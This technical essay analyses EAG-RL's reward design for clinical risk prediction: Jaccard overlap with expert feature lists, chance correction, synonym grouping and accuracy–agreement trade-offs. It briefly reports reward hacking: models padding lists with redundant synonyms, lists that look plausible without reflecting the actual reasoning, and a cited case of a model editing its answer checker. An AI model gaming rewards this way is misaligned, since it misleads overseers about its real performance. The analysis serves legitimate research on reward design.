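When a response has a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once the ratio passes 1 plus an upper bound. A lower bound limits decreases in the same way when the advantage is negative. Both bounds are usually 0.2.

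*DAPO* shows how the upper bound limits unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The model therefore puts more and more probability on the tokens it already favors, and its responses to a prompt become nearly identical. *DAPO* calls this entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is 0 when one token has all of it. DAPO raises the upper bound to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports that a higher upper bound helps preserve entropy.

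Fang and colleagues worry that a model suffering from entropy collapse would keep naming the same few features for every patient. They make the upper bound depend on how uncertain the model was when it wrote its list. A program averages the entropy over the tokens that name the features, then converts the average into a bound:

upper bound = 0.2 + 0.2 × (response's entropy − lowest in group) / (highest in group − lowest in group)

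If three responses had average entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, their upper bounds would be 0.2, 0.275 and 0.4. In the last response, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.014. The looser bound applies to the whole response, although its size depends only on the feature names.

The formula is meant to let the model learn more from lists it was unsure about, but entropy is a rough guide to which lists those should be. High entropy may reflect uncertainty between two important features, or between two names for the same feature. The formula also depends only on differences within the group, so the most uncertain response always gets 0.4, even if it was barely more uncertain than the others.

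The effect also depends on how many updates the trainer makes with each batch, which Fang and colleagues don't report. The ratio starts at 1, so the bound cannot matter until after the first update. With only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the size of the bound would make no difference, but DAPO makes 16. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also cautions that the bound may affect models of different sizes differently, and DAPO used a model with 32 billion parameters, while EAG-RL uses models with 3 to 8 billion.

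### Why EAG-RL scores a written list

Although ConCare's lists come from attention weights, Fang and colleagues give two reasons for comparing them with lists the language model writes rather than with the model's own attention weights.

One problem is that the two kinds of attention do not correspond. ConCare's final stage has one weight for each feature. A language model typically has hundreds of attention heads across many layers, and each head assigns weights between tokens. The line for systolic blood pressure, for example, takes up several tokens, and those tokens get different weights in every head and at every point in the response. There is no obvious way to combine these weights into one number for systolic blood pressure. Fang and colleagues warn that forcing a match could give the model misleading training signals.

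Their other reason is the memory and time required. Each head has a weight for every pair of tokens, so a text of 2,000 tokens involves up to 4 million weights per head. Modern software avoids storing them. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to compute attention in small blocks within a chip's fastest memory, without writing the full table of weights to its main memory. In one test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, this cut the data moved to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Reading out every weight would lose much of that saving, and EAG-RL would have to do it for eight responses per prompt.

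The mismatch seems the stronger reason. Fang and colleagues don't report how much computation the weights would require, and a trainer would not need every weight. It could let the model finish its response as usual and then calculate only the weights from the tokens of the final risk back to the record, which would take far less computation. It would still have to decide which heads and layers to count.

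A written list takes little compute to score, is easy for a doctor to read, and works with any expert source that can name features. The drawback is that EAG-RL doesn't directly shape part of the model's computation, as a reward based on attention weights would.

Turning attention into a list also discards information. ConCare gives each feature a graded weight, but the expert list only includes or omits it. An entry such as "glucose" doesn't show whether the high first reading or the steep fall after it mattered. The model can therefore match the expert's entry while misreading the values behind it. After training, the model's response about the 81-year-old still described a rise in diastolic blood pressure from 57 to 70 as a "notable drop". Diastolic pressure was not on ConCare's list, but if it had been, the entry would have earned full credit.

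## How overlap is scored, and what the score leaves out

EAG-RL scores a model list by its Jaccard similarity to the expert list, or J for short:

J = shared features / distinct features across both lists

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Grove Karl Gilbert used this ratio in 1884 to evaluate predictions, and Paul Jaccard later arrived at it independently.

### From shared features to a score

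Precision and recall also start from the number of shared features. Precision is the share of the model list that also appears on the expert list, and recall is the share of the expert list that the model named. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it follows directly from J:

F1 = 2 × J / (1 + J)

For two lists of five features, precision, recall and F1 are all equal to the number of shared features divided by five. J is lower, except at the two ends:

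| Shared features | Distinct features | J | F1 | Gain in J from the last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

J and F1 always rank two model lists in the same order, but they weight matches differently. Each match adds 0.2 to F1. The fifth match adds three times as much to J as the first, because each match increases the number of shared features and reduces the number of distinct features across the two lists. As a result, two models that both share an average of 2.5 features per patient with the expert can have different average J scores. A model that shares two features for half of its patients and three for the other half has an average J of 0.34, while a model that shares none for half and all five for the other half has an average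 of 0.50.

J also doesn't count features that both lists omit, which is sensible here. Before training, the model's list for the 81-year-old woman shared two of the 18 available features with ConCare's, and both lists omitted ten. Counting those ten as agreement would give a score of 12/18, or 0.67, even though the model's list missed most of what the expert highlighted.

The formula doesn't limit the length of a list. The EAG-RL prompt requests five features, but a model that listed all 18 instead would have a J of 5/18, or 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 it got for this patient with five. Adding a single feature at random can also raise the expected score. If a five-item list has two matches, then three of the 13 remaining features are on the expert list, and adding one of the 13 at random raises the expected J from 0.25 to about 0.26. If the list already has three matches, a random addition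 lowers the expected J. Cutting every list off after five entries would close this loophole.

### Three scores for the same list

Fang and colleagues print both model lists for the 81-year-old next to ConCare's:

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Expert list | Age & sex, pH, glucose, height, systolic blood pressure |
| Model list before training | Glucose, diastolic blood pressure, fraction of inspired oxygen, respiratory rate, pH |
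| Model list after training | Glucose, diastolic blood pressure, pH, age, sex |

The list from before training matches on glucose and pH. The score of the later list depends on how a program handles "age & sex", which is one entry on the expert list and two on the model's:

| Matching rule | J before training | J after training |
|---|---|---|
| Names must match exactly | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
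| Merge the model's "age" and "sex" | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Split the expert's "age & sex" | 2/9 = 0.22 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

Depending on the rule, training therefore left the similarity unchanged, doubled it, or multiplied it by about 2.6. The paper's formula is defined on two given sets and does not specify which rule applies. Fang and colleagues report an overlap of 2/5 before training and 3/5 after. Those figures are recall, counting age and sex as one feature, and neither is the value of J that the reward would use.

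In this case, the increase in overlap is weak evidence for the EAG-RL paper's claim that the method steers the model towards clinically important features. The trained model and ConCare agree on only two measurements, glucose and pH, and the model had already listed both before training. The one new match is age and sex, which appear at the top of every patient's record.

Exact matching could also reject a correct feature because of how the model writes its name. The record misspells the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, as "Glascow". The untrained model corrected the spelling, so it could have received no credit for naming the right feature. The prompt's sample response includes "age 85" and "low MAP" (mean arterial pressure, which the record calls "mean blood pressure"). Entries like these would fail an exact match even when the model agreed with the expert. Reinforcement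 learning would probably teach the model to use the record's names in time, but J would then rise without any change in the evidence the model chose.

### How much overlap chance would produce

An overlap of two features out of five is less impressive than it sounds. The record has 17 measured features, and age and sex make an eighteenth. If someone drew two lists of five at random from these 18, the lists would share 25/18, or about 1.4, features on average. The full distribution comes from counting the possible draws:

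| Shared features | Probability | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 41.7% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 33.4% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1 |

A random list has an expected J of about 0.17, and 43% of random lists share at least two features with the expert list. The untrained model's list for the 81-year-old was therefore hardly better than a random draw. After training, the list has four entries once age and sex are merged, and only about 4% of random four-item lists would share three or more features with the expert list. But Fang and colleagues chose this patient to illustrate an improvement, so the result is weak evidence about the typical patient. They published the overlap for this case only, with no average over the test set.

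Random lists are also too easy a comparison, because ConCare probably doesn't highlight all 18 features equally often. If five features each appeared on 60% of its lists, a model that wrote those five for every patient would share three features with the expert on average. Its average J would be at least 0.43 without using any of the patients' measurements. A better comparison, which needs no new training or clinicians, would score each model list against the expert list of a different patient, chosen at random. Only the part of J above that level would reflect agreement about the individual patient.

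### What a matching name leaves out

Both lists contain only names, so J cannot reflect anything else the expert or the model said about a feature. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), researchers interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of these, 21 mentioned different top features, which is the only kind of disagreement J measures. But 18 mentioned a different order among the top features, and 19 mentioned a different direction. One gave the example of a loan refusal with two explanations. In one, a past bankruptcy counted against the applicant, and in the other it counted in the applicant's favour.

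In the hospital case, too, the score ignored whether the model treated the evidence as a good or bad sign. Before training, the model described the fall in the woman's glucose from 484 to 178 as a possible sign of treatment and gave her a 25% risk of death. After training, it cited the 484 reading as a sign of uncontrolled diabetes and gave her an 85% risk. Both responses earned the same credit for naming glucose, though they interpreted it in nearly opposite ways.

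The score doesn't depend on the values behind a name either. The trained model called the rise in diastolic pressure from 57 to 70 a drop, and this mistake did not lower J. The record also lists the woman's weight as 62.2 and then 119.8 on the same day, which must be a recording error or a change of units. A careful reader would point this out, but J has no term that rewards doing so.

J also scores features one at a time, but a diagnosis often depends on a combination. Very high glucose, acidic blood and fast breathing together can point to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous but treatable complication of diabetes. The list from before training included all three signs, but the response never connected them. The later list dropped respiratory rate and added age and sex, which raised its J under any rule that recognises the match. J does not measure the reasoning in the subquestions, so that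 reasoning could be good, bad or self-contradictory without changing the score.

Finally, J gives equal credit for every entry on the expert list. Diastolic pressure is the only entry on the trained list that ConCare did not highlight. If the model replaced it with either systolic pressure or height, J would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, with age and sex merged, even though EAG-RL's own rating prompt discourages subquestions about height. Height might be somewhat informative for this patient, but the reward would be the same if it weren't.

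### Features that can stand in for each other

Several of the 18 features overlap in content. Three are blood pressures: systolic (the peak at each heartbeat), diastolic (the low point between beats) and mean. Another four belong to the Glasgow coma scale, and one of these is the total of the other three. A model that names diastolic pressure when the expert list has systolic earns as little as one that names temperature, even if the two pressures were chosen out of the same concern about the patient's circulation.

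This makes part of the reward close to arbitrary. When two features carry much the same information, a network like ConCare can rely on either, and a small difference in their weights decides which one is listed. The language model is then rewarded for matching the expert's choice between near-equivalents. Related features aren't always interchangeable, however. The 81-year-old's systolic pressure fell only from 96 to 94, while her diastolic pressure rose by 13 points. Someone worried about low blood pressure would do better to cite the systolic readings.

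Researchers who study feature selection met this problem long before anyone used overlap as a reward. They run a selection method on different samples of the data and check whether it keeps choosing the same features. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists the overlap scores used for this check, and only one of them, the "percentage of overlapping features related", accounts for correlations between features. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares newer scores that give credit for similar features, calculating them for all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. Every adjusted score behaved very differently from the unadjusted one, so crediting substitutes can change which lists count as similar.

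EAG-RL could give partial credit for related features. If a developer counted diastolic pressure as 0.6 of a match with systolic, the trained list would have 3.6 matches instead of 3, the number of distinct features would fall from 6 to 5.4, and J would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. The program would have to pair each entry with at most one partner, or a model could list all three blood pressures and get credit for each. The developer would also have to choose the weight, here 0.6. One option is to use the correlation between the two features in the training records, but features that are correlated across thousands of patients can still diverge in a particular patient.

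### Grouping synonyms

A blunter fix is to group equivalent names and count a match whenever both lists contain a name from the same group. The best worked example comes from emotion recognition. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, use GRPO to train a model to list, in any words it chooses, the emotions a person shows in a video. The people who labelled the videos also chose their own words, so the scoring program has to count "joyful" and "happy" as a match.

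It groups the words in three steps:

1. It reduces different forms of a word to one, so "happier" and "happiness" become "happy".
2. It replaces synonyms with a single word, using lists that a language model wrote over several attempts.
3. It maps the result to a broader category on an emotion wheel, a chart with basic emotions at the centre and finer shades around the edge.

Psychologists don't agree on one wheel, so the program repeats the last step with five. For each wheel, it removes duplicates and calculates F1 between the model's groups and the human ones, then it averages the five scores. The emotion list is the model's answer, so this is an outcome reward. A variant scores the emotion words in the model's written reasoning against the same human labels, which is closer to an attention-alignment reward. Used on its own, the variant worked about as well.

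*AffectGPT-RL* also has a reward based on Jaccard similarity, but it compares the emotions in the model's reasoning with those in its own answer. It therefore rewards consistency and involves no expert. This reward did not improve results when used alone. Lian and colleagues think the model had already learned this consistency during earlier fine-tuning.

Grouping opened a loophole. Because the program removed duplicates before scoring, adding a synonym cost nothing, while each new word was another chance to match a human label. The model learned to write long lists of redundant emotions. Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than the human labels contained. They tried three versions:

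| Penalty | Formula | Multiplier for 6 words against 3 labels | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 68.39 |
| Strictest | 1 / (extra words + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| Middle | number of labels / number of words | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| Loosest | log(number of labels) / log(number of words) | 0.61 | 68.05 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered accuracy by less than one point, a small loss compared with the gain from reinforcement learning (the starting model scored 62.52). The strictest penalty also led to "reward degradation", so the paper recommends the other two. Those two were almost equally accurate over three runs, with the middle penalty averaging 68.05 and the loosest 68.00. But the loosest penalty gives no reward to any list of two or more words when a video has just one human label, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

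Matching names is much simpler for hospital records, because a developer can list every accepted name for 18 features by hand. Treating all blood pressures as one group would raise J for the 81-year-old from 0.25 to 0.43 before training and from 0.50 to 0.80 after it, but it would reward the entry that the model justified with a nonexistent drop in diastolic pressure. Broader groups also raise the score expected by chance. Merging the blood pressures into one feature and the four coma-scale entries into another would leave 13 features, and two random lists of five would then have an expected J of 0.25 instead of 0.17. The program should count entries towards the five-item limit before merging them, to avoid the loophole in *AffectGPT-RL*.

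If names are too varied for a handwritten table, a program can compare their meanings numerically. *EvidenceRL* (2026) uses BioLORD-2023, a model that turns medical phrases into vectors, and accepts two phrases as a match if their similarity is at least 0.80. Across 24,896 pairs, a separate judge agreed with 98.0% of the matches it accepted. Most of the 145 false matches were close calls, such as "Left Bundle Branch Block" against a phrase that described the same heart condition together with another one. That is a good record for diagnoses, but feature names might be harder, because "systolic blood pressure" and "diastolic blood pressure" differ by one word and mean different things. A developer would have to test the threshold on such pairs.

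### Unequal weights for features and mistakes

Muscato and colleagues count it against plain overlap scores that they disregard how important each item is. Weighted Jaccard similarity addresses this by giving each feature an amount instead of a yes or no:

weighted J = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

For each feature, the program adds the smaller of the expert's and the model's weights to the numerator and the larger to the denominator. A feature missing from a list has a weight of 0 there. Suppose the expert divides 100 points among five features: age and sex 30, pH 25, glucose 20, height 13 and systolic pressure 12. One model copies this division but gives systolic pressure's 12 points to diastolic pressure, so its weighted J is 88/112, or 0.79. Another copies it but gives the 30 points for age and sex to diastolic pressure, and scores 70/130, or 0.54. Plain J would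 be 0.67 for both.

The drawback is that the model has to write down weights as well as names, and these weights may be no more than plausible numbers. The expert's weights would also have to be reliable enough to justify relying on them more. With ConCare's attention weights, the reward would teach the model to reproduce small differences that may mean nothing.

The Tversky index leaves the features equal but treats the two kinds of mistake differently:

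Tversky index = shared / (shared + a × features only the model lists + b × features only the expert lists)

Setting a and b to 1 gives J, and setting both to 0.5 gives F1. The index becomes recall when a = 0 and b = 1, and precision when a = 1 and b = 0. A lower a seems fair when the expert list is incomplete. ConCare's list stops after a few features, so a model that names the expert's sixth choice has not really made a mistake.

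Leniency towards extra entries can reward a model for listing every feature. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the trained model's list for the 81-year-old scores 0.63, with age and sex merged, while a list of all 18 features scores 0.66. The developer would need to enforce the limit of five entries, and at a fixed length the leniency makes much less difference.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried Jaccard similarity as a reward but chose one close to recall. They trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions that require linking several facts, such as which disease causes a symptom and which drug treats that disease. Each question came with a chain of facts from a medical database, and the reward they chose was for covering the entities in that chain. The Jaccard reward instead compared the words of the model's response with those of a line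 of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the same question. It did worse, and they suspect that it led the model to imitate the style of Gemini's reasoning. Comparing whole texts probably encourages imitation more than comparing five feature names, so the result doesn't transfer directly to EAG-RL.

Their preferred reward starts from coverage, the share of words from the chain's entities that appear in the response:

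coverage reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two of those words appear, up to a maximum of 1.5

A response that covers half of a four-word chain earns 0.9. Coverage alone does not penalize irrelevant text, so Kansal and Jha also reduce the reward for repetitive responses. The bonus for a second match is meant to discourage trivial overlaps, but it would do little in EAG-RL, where 43% of random lists would have at least two matches.

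### Correcting for chance

*A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) collects five properties that researchers want from a score for how consistently a method selects features. The score should rise with overlap, stay within fixed limits, correct for chance overlap, work for sets of any size, and reach its maximum only when the sets are identical. J has most of these properties, but it does not correct for chance and is undefined when both lists are empty.

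Kuncheva's index does. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes it and J as apparently the two most widely accepted scores for comparing sets of features. For two lists of the same length it is:

Kuncheva's index = (shared × total features − length²) / (length × (total features − length))

With 18 features and lists of five, this becomes (18 × shared − 25) / 65. Two lists that overlap as much as chance predicts score 0, and identical lists score 1. The untrained model's two matches score 0.17, one match scores −0.11 and none scores −0.38. The correction matters because the record has only 18 features. With 1,000 features, two random lists of five would share 0.025 features on average, and there would be almost nothing to correct. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports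 J and this index side by side for features selected from medical records. Papers on attention-alignment rewards could do the same with little extra work.

The index has a practical drawback, which is that both lists must have the same length. The trained list for the 81-year-old has four entries once age and sex are merged, so the formula no longer applies. A developer can instead work out the expected J for lists of the actual lengths and rescale:

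corrected J = (J − expected J) / (1 − expected J)

For a list of four against a list of five, the expected J is 0.15. The corrected score is then 0.09 before training and 0.41 after.

Chance correction matters more for reporting results than for training. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so subtracting 0.17 from the J of every response leaves all the advantages unchanged. Dividing by 0.83 only gives the lists slightly more influence relative to the predicted risk. To change what the model learns, the correction has to differ between features, for example by giving less credit for a feature that appears on most patients' expert lists. That would discourage the model from giving the same list of risk factors for every patient, but it would also penalise the model for naming blood pressure when blood pressure really was the problem.

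### Order and direction

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* also defines three scores for what plain overlap omits. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position on both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction on both, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions. Each count is divided by the length of the lists.

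*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* applies these measures to six methods of explaining a neural network's predictions of reoffending, comparing each method's top five of seven features. The methods agreed more on which features mattered than on their order or direction. Part of that gap was inevitable, because any two lists of five features drawn from the same seven must share at least three.

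Rank agreement would be a harsh reward. If the expert's order is A, B, C, D, E and the model writes B, C, D, E, A, then J is 1 but rank agreement is 0. A gentler score averages the overlap between the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top five, which gives 0.58 in this example. It rewards a model for putting the expert's leading features near the top without requiring exact positions. Using either score would require changing EAG-RL's prompt, which asks for five important features but doesn't specify an order. If the printed lists for the 81-year-old are in order of importance, rank agreement was 0 both before and after training.

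Rewarding direction would require a signed expert signal, such as SHAP's estimates of each feature's contribution, because ConCare's attention weights have no sign. The model would then have to write "low pH, raises risk" instead of "pH", and a program would have to parse it. Even that would not establish whether the model had read the record correctly, because a response could name the right direction for the wrong reason. A program could catch the mistake about diastolic pressure without an expert by comparing 57 with 70.

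## The trade-off between accuracy and agreement

EAG-RL adds the overlap score to the outcome reward, so a better list of features can make up for a slightly worse prediction. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on how useful the expert's features are for each patient and how much each match adds to the reward.

### Helpful, redundant and wrong lists

If the expert highlights a useful feature that the model has overlooked, using and naming that feature raises both rewards. Suppose half of a group of patients have blood that stays acidic, and 65% of them die, compared with 25% of the others. A model that ignores pH does best by stating a risk of 0.45 for everyone. If it uses pH, it can state 0.65 or 0.25, which raises its average outcome reward by 0.083 (leaving out the margin bonus, as all the sums below do). Naming pH also increases its overlap with the expert's highlights.

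A feature can also be relevant but redundant. A model that has already used a patient's systolic pressure may get no new information from the mean pressure. Adding the mean pressure to its list of evidence then improves the overlap with the expert's highlights without changing the prediction.

The accuracy and agreement rewards conflict when the expert's list is wrong for the patient. Suppose ConCare leaves pH off its list for these patients and includes height. If replacing pH with height takes the model from two matches to three, the extra match raises the combined reward by 0.071. Losing the information in pH lowers it by 0.6 × 0.083, or 0.050. A model that could use only the features it lists would therefore get a higher reward by dropping pH, even though its predictions would get worse.

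If an expert highlights height but pH predicts the outcome better, a language model can list height, base its risk estimate on pH, and earn both rewards in full. In principle, then, the combined reward doesn't force a trade-off, but the list would be plausible without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. In practice, the list and the prediction are unlikely to become completely independent, because the model writes the risk estimate after the list and each training update changes the parameters that produce both.

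EAG-RL's formula also gives ConCare's list the same credit whether or not ConCare predicted that patient's outcome correctly.

### What a match is worth

With a weight of 0.6 on the outcome reward, going from two matched features to three adds 0.4 × (0.43 − 0.25), or 0.071, to the combined reward. Raising the probability of the true outcome from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.6 × ln(0.90/0.80), which is also 0.071. The other matches have different prices, because each one adds more to Jaccard similarity than the last:

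| Match | Added to the combined reward | Equivalent rise in the probability of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.044 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Second | 0.056 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Third | 0.071 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Fourth | 0.095 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Fifth | 0.133 | 0.80 to 0.999 |

Because the outcome reward is a logarithm, the difference in that reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The third match therefore also makes up for a fall in probability from 0.45 to 0.40. At the extreme, a response with a perfect list and a probability of 0.50 earns about the same total reward as one with no matches and a probability of 0.97.

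The margin bonus would increase the reward for accuracy. If β were 1, raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.90 would add 0.131 to the reward instead of 0.071. The actual trade-off between accuracy and agreement therefore depends on β, which Fang and colleagues don't report. They confirm the weight of 0.6 only for the warm-up stage and compare it only with an ablation that removes the overlap score, so their results can't show at what weight accuracy would start to fall.

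### How group normalisation changes the price

GRPO compares responses only within a group, so the influence of each reward component depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, warns that a high-variance component can dominate the advantage even when the others have substantial weights.

Here are four invented responses about a patient who survived:

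| Risk of death | Shared features | Combined reward | Advantage from outcome reward alone | Advantage from combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.014 | +1.16 | −1.33 |
| 0.06 | 2 | 0.063 | +0.65 | +0.12 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.050 | −0.38 | −0.26 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.108 | −1.44 | +1.46 |

The least accurate response gets the highest advantage and the most accurate gets the lowest. The predictions are nearly equal, so agreement alone determines which response training reinforces. After weighting, the overlap scores vary 3.6 times as much as the outcome rewards. The weight on the outcome reward would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.84 to give the two parts equal influence in this group.

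Groups like this are probably common. In the MIMIC-IV training set, 8,028 of 8,750 patients survived, and a reasonable model will predict a low risk for most of them every time. Predictions also become more alike as training improves them. *SAW* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained to use software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. The correctness reward soon varied little relative to its average, while the format reward kept varying for most of the training.

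When predictions differ widely, the outcome reward still outweighs the agreement reward. If some responses give a dying patient a risk of 0.25 and others give 0.85, no list of evidence can earn enough agreement reward to make up the difference. Agreement therefore has the most influence when the predictions are already similar. This does little harm if the predictions are also accurate. Moving a survivor's risk from 0.05 to 0.10 is a small error, though it can lower AUROC and AUPRC if it ranks the survivor above a patient who died.

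### Measured trade-offs

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured the trade-off in models much simpler than today's language models. They trained each classifier to predict the label from the full text and to be more confident when given the words that people had highlighted than when given random words from the same text. They varied the weights on these two objectives, producing 30 models in their main experiment. To measure agreement, they ranked the words with LIME and compared the ranking with the human highlights, using AUPRC.

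The effect on accuracy varied a lot. On hate speech, a small neural network called DistilBERT lost 0.80 points of accuracy for a gain of 1.11 points in agreement, while a word-count model lost 9.35 points for a gain of 6.96. On film reviews and tweets, five of the six models gained on both measures, and the sixth lost only 0.28 points of accuracy. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Resck and colleagues chose each compromise by eye from the test results. But they adjusted only the final layer of each neural network, which left it little room to satisfy both objectives. A language model that can change its reasoning throughout might lose less accuracy.

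*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) is closer to EAG-RL. The American College of Radiology publishes guidelines that rate how appropriate a scan is for a patient's condition and explain why. Tziakouri and Menolascina collected about 1,800 of these ratings, covering 30 conditions, and had a language model condense the explanations into short claims. They then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to choose among three ratings.

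Three of their versions read the same summaries of the medical studies that the guidelines cite, and differed only in their rewards. The first earned reward for the right rating and the right format. The second could also earn up to 1 point from a small language model that compared its reasoning with the experts'. The third earned a score for how similar its sentences were to the experts' claims, but only if its rating was right. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the three ratings, so the rarer ratings count as much as the common one:

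| Reward for reasoning | Macro F1 | Macro F1 on four new conditions | Agreement with expert reasoning (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 40.5% | 7.28 |
| Added score | 52.7% | 46.6% | 7.57 |
| Similarity, if the rating is right | 51.6% | 44.5% | 7.67 |

Accuracy and agreement rose together, so there is no sign of a trade-off here, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The same panel wrote the ratings and the explanations, so the expert evidence always supported the right answer, which isn't guaranteed for ConCare's list. An explanation that a scan adds nothing useful also nearly reveals the rating, whereas "pH, glucose" doesn't reveal whether a patient died.

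It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' reasoning. Agreement rose by less than half a point out of ten, and Tziakouri and Menolascina didn't test a version rewarded for matching explanations from the wrong cases. A more detailed reward might have helped regardless of its content.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is less direct evidence, because it rewards resemblance to human work in general rather than agreement about evidence. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in programs. If a fix passed its tests, the reward was a second model's estimate of the probability that a human had written it; otherwise, the reward was 0.

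Rewarding the model for both passing the tests and resembling human edits raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as rewarding it for passing the tests alone. It also kept the edits about as small as human ones, whereas the model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite the whole program. A reward for resemblance alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. In story writing, where another language model judged quality, the model trained only to beat human stories won slightly more often than the one also rewarded for resemblance. However, over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

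### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

Lowering the weight on agreement may not do much to protect accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and the rate rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward almost regardless of the weights. Learning which features ConCare usually highlights is probably easier than predicting death, so the same could happen in EAG-RL.

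Giving the length reward only to responses with correct answers worked better. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this condition, or gate, raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. But it also raised the share of overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%, so it favoured accuracy without removing the trade-off.

In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) limit when a model can earn a reward for agreement. Their models solve mathematics problems in labelled steps, such as planning, calling a calculator and verifying the result. The alignment reward rises with the share of steps and operations in a reference solution that also appear in the model's solution. A response can earn this reward only if it gets the right answer or uses the calculator well enough, so a response with a wrong answer can still earn it. Alignment also has the lowest weight, at 0.25, compared with 2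 for a correct answer, 1 for calculator use and 0.5 for an orderly process.

On GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with different rewards got these results:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 85.96% |
| No alignment reward | 84.12% |
| No gating | 82.95% |

At face value, the results show that rewarding agreement without a gate was worse than not rewarding it at all, but the evidence is thin. The last two versions differ by about 15 of the 1,319 test problems, which could be chance. *ARCHER* also uses "gating" for the rule that rewards calculator calls only where the reference solution needs them, so the last version may have dropped that rule as well as the gate on alignment. The reference solutions are also reliable, since they lead to the known answers.

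Mortality prediction has no simple right answer to use as a gate, because the model outputs a probability. Rewarding overlap only when the risk is on the correct side of 0.5 would work poorly. A model that gave every patient a low risk, regardless of their records, would pass this gate for the survivors, who make up 92% of the training patients, and fail it for everyone who died, so it would learn almost nothing from the expert about the patients who matter most. A better gate might compare the risk with the death rate of about 8%, and allow the reward when the risk is above that rate for a patient who died or below it for a survivor.

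A stricter version multiplies the two scores, as Tziakouri and Menolascina's third model and the bug-fixing model did, so a correct answer earns little if it doesn't resemble the expert's. This can be useful when the outcome reward is flawed. Damani and colleagues also tested an arithmetic task in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. A cheating response still earned the reward for passing the check when the scores were added, but almost nothing when they were multiplied, once the second model had learned to recognise cheating. On bug fixing, the sum and the product worked about equally well.

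EAG-RL couldn't multiply its existing outcome and overlap scores. Without the bonus, its outcome reward is the logarithm of a probability and therefore negative, so a higher overlap would lower the product. EAG-RL would have to use the probability itself, or a score of 1 for a prediction on the correct side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

### Separate advantages and constraints

Liu and colleagues' main proposal, GDPO, addresses unequal variation. It calculates each reward's advantage separately within the group, adds the advantages using the chosen weights, and rescales the totals across the whole training batch. For the four responses about the survivor, the totals before rescaling are +0.17, +0.36, −0.26 and −0.26. The highest total now belongs to a response with a good prediction and a middling list, instead of the least accurate response.

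On the mathematics task, the untrained model scored 55.4% on AIME. Training with GRPO lowered the score to 50.2%, and training with GDPO lowered it to 53.1%. Only GDPO with the gate that Liu and colleagues added improved accuracy while shortening the responses, scoring 57.7%.

However, separate advantages can also increase the influence of the lists. One of the earlier invented responses about the 81-year-old woman gave a good risk estimate of 0.85 but matched none of ConCare's features. Its advantage was +0.73 under EAG-RL's combined reward and would be +0.24 with separate advantages, before rescaling. The wide gap between the predictions had limited the lists' influence under the combined reward, and GDPO shrinks that gap to a standard size.

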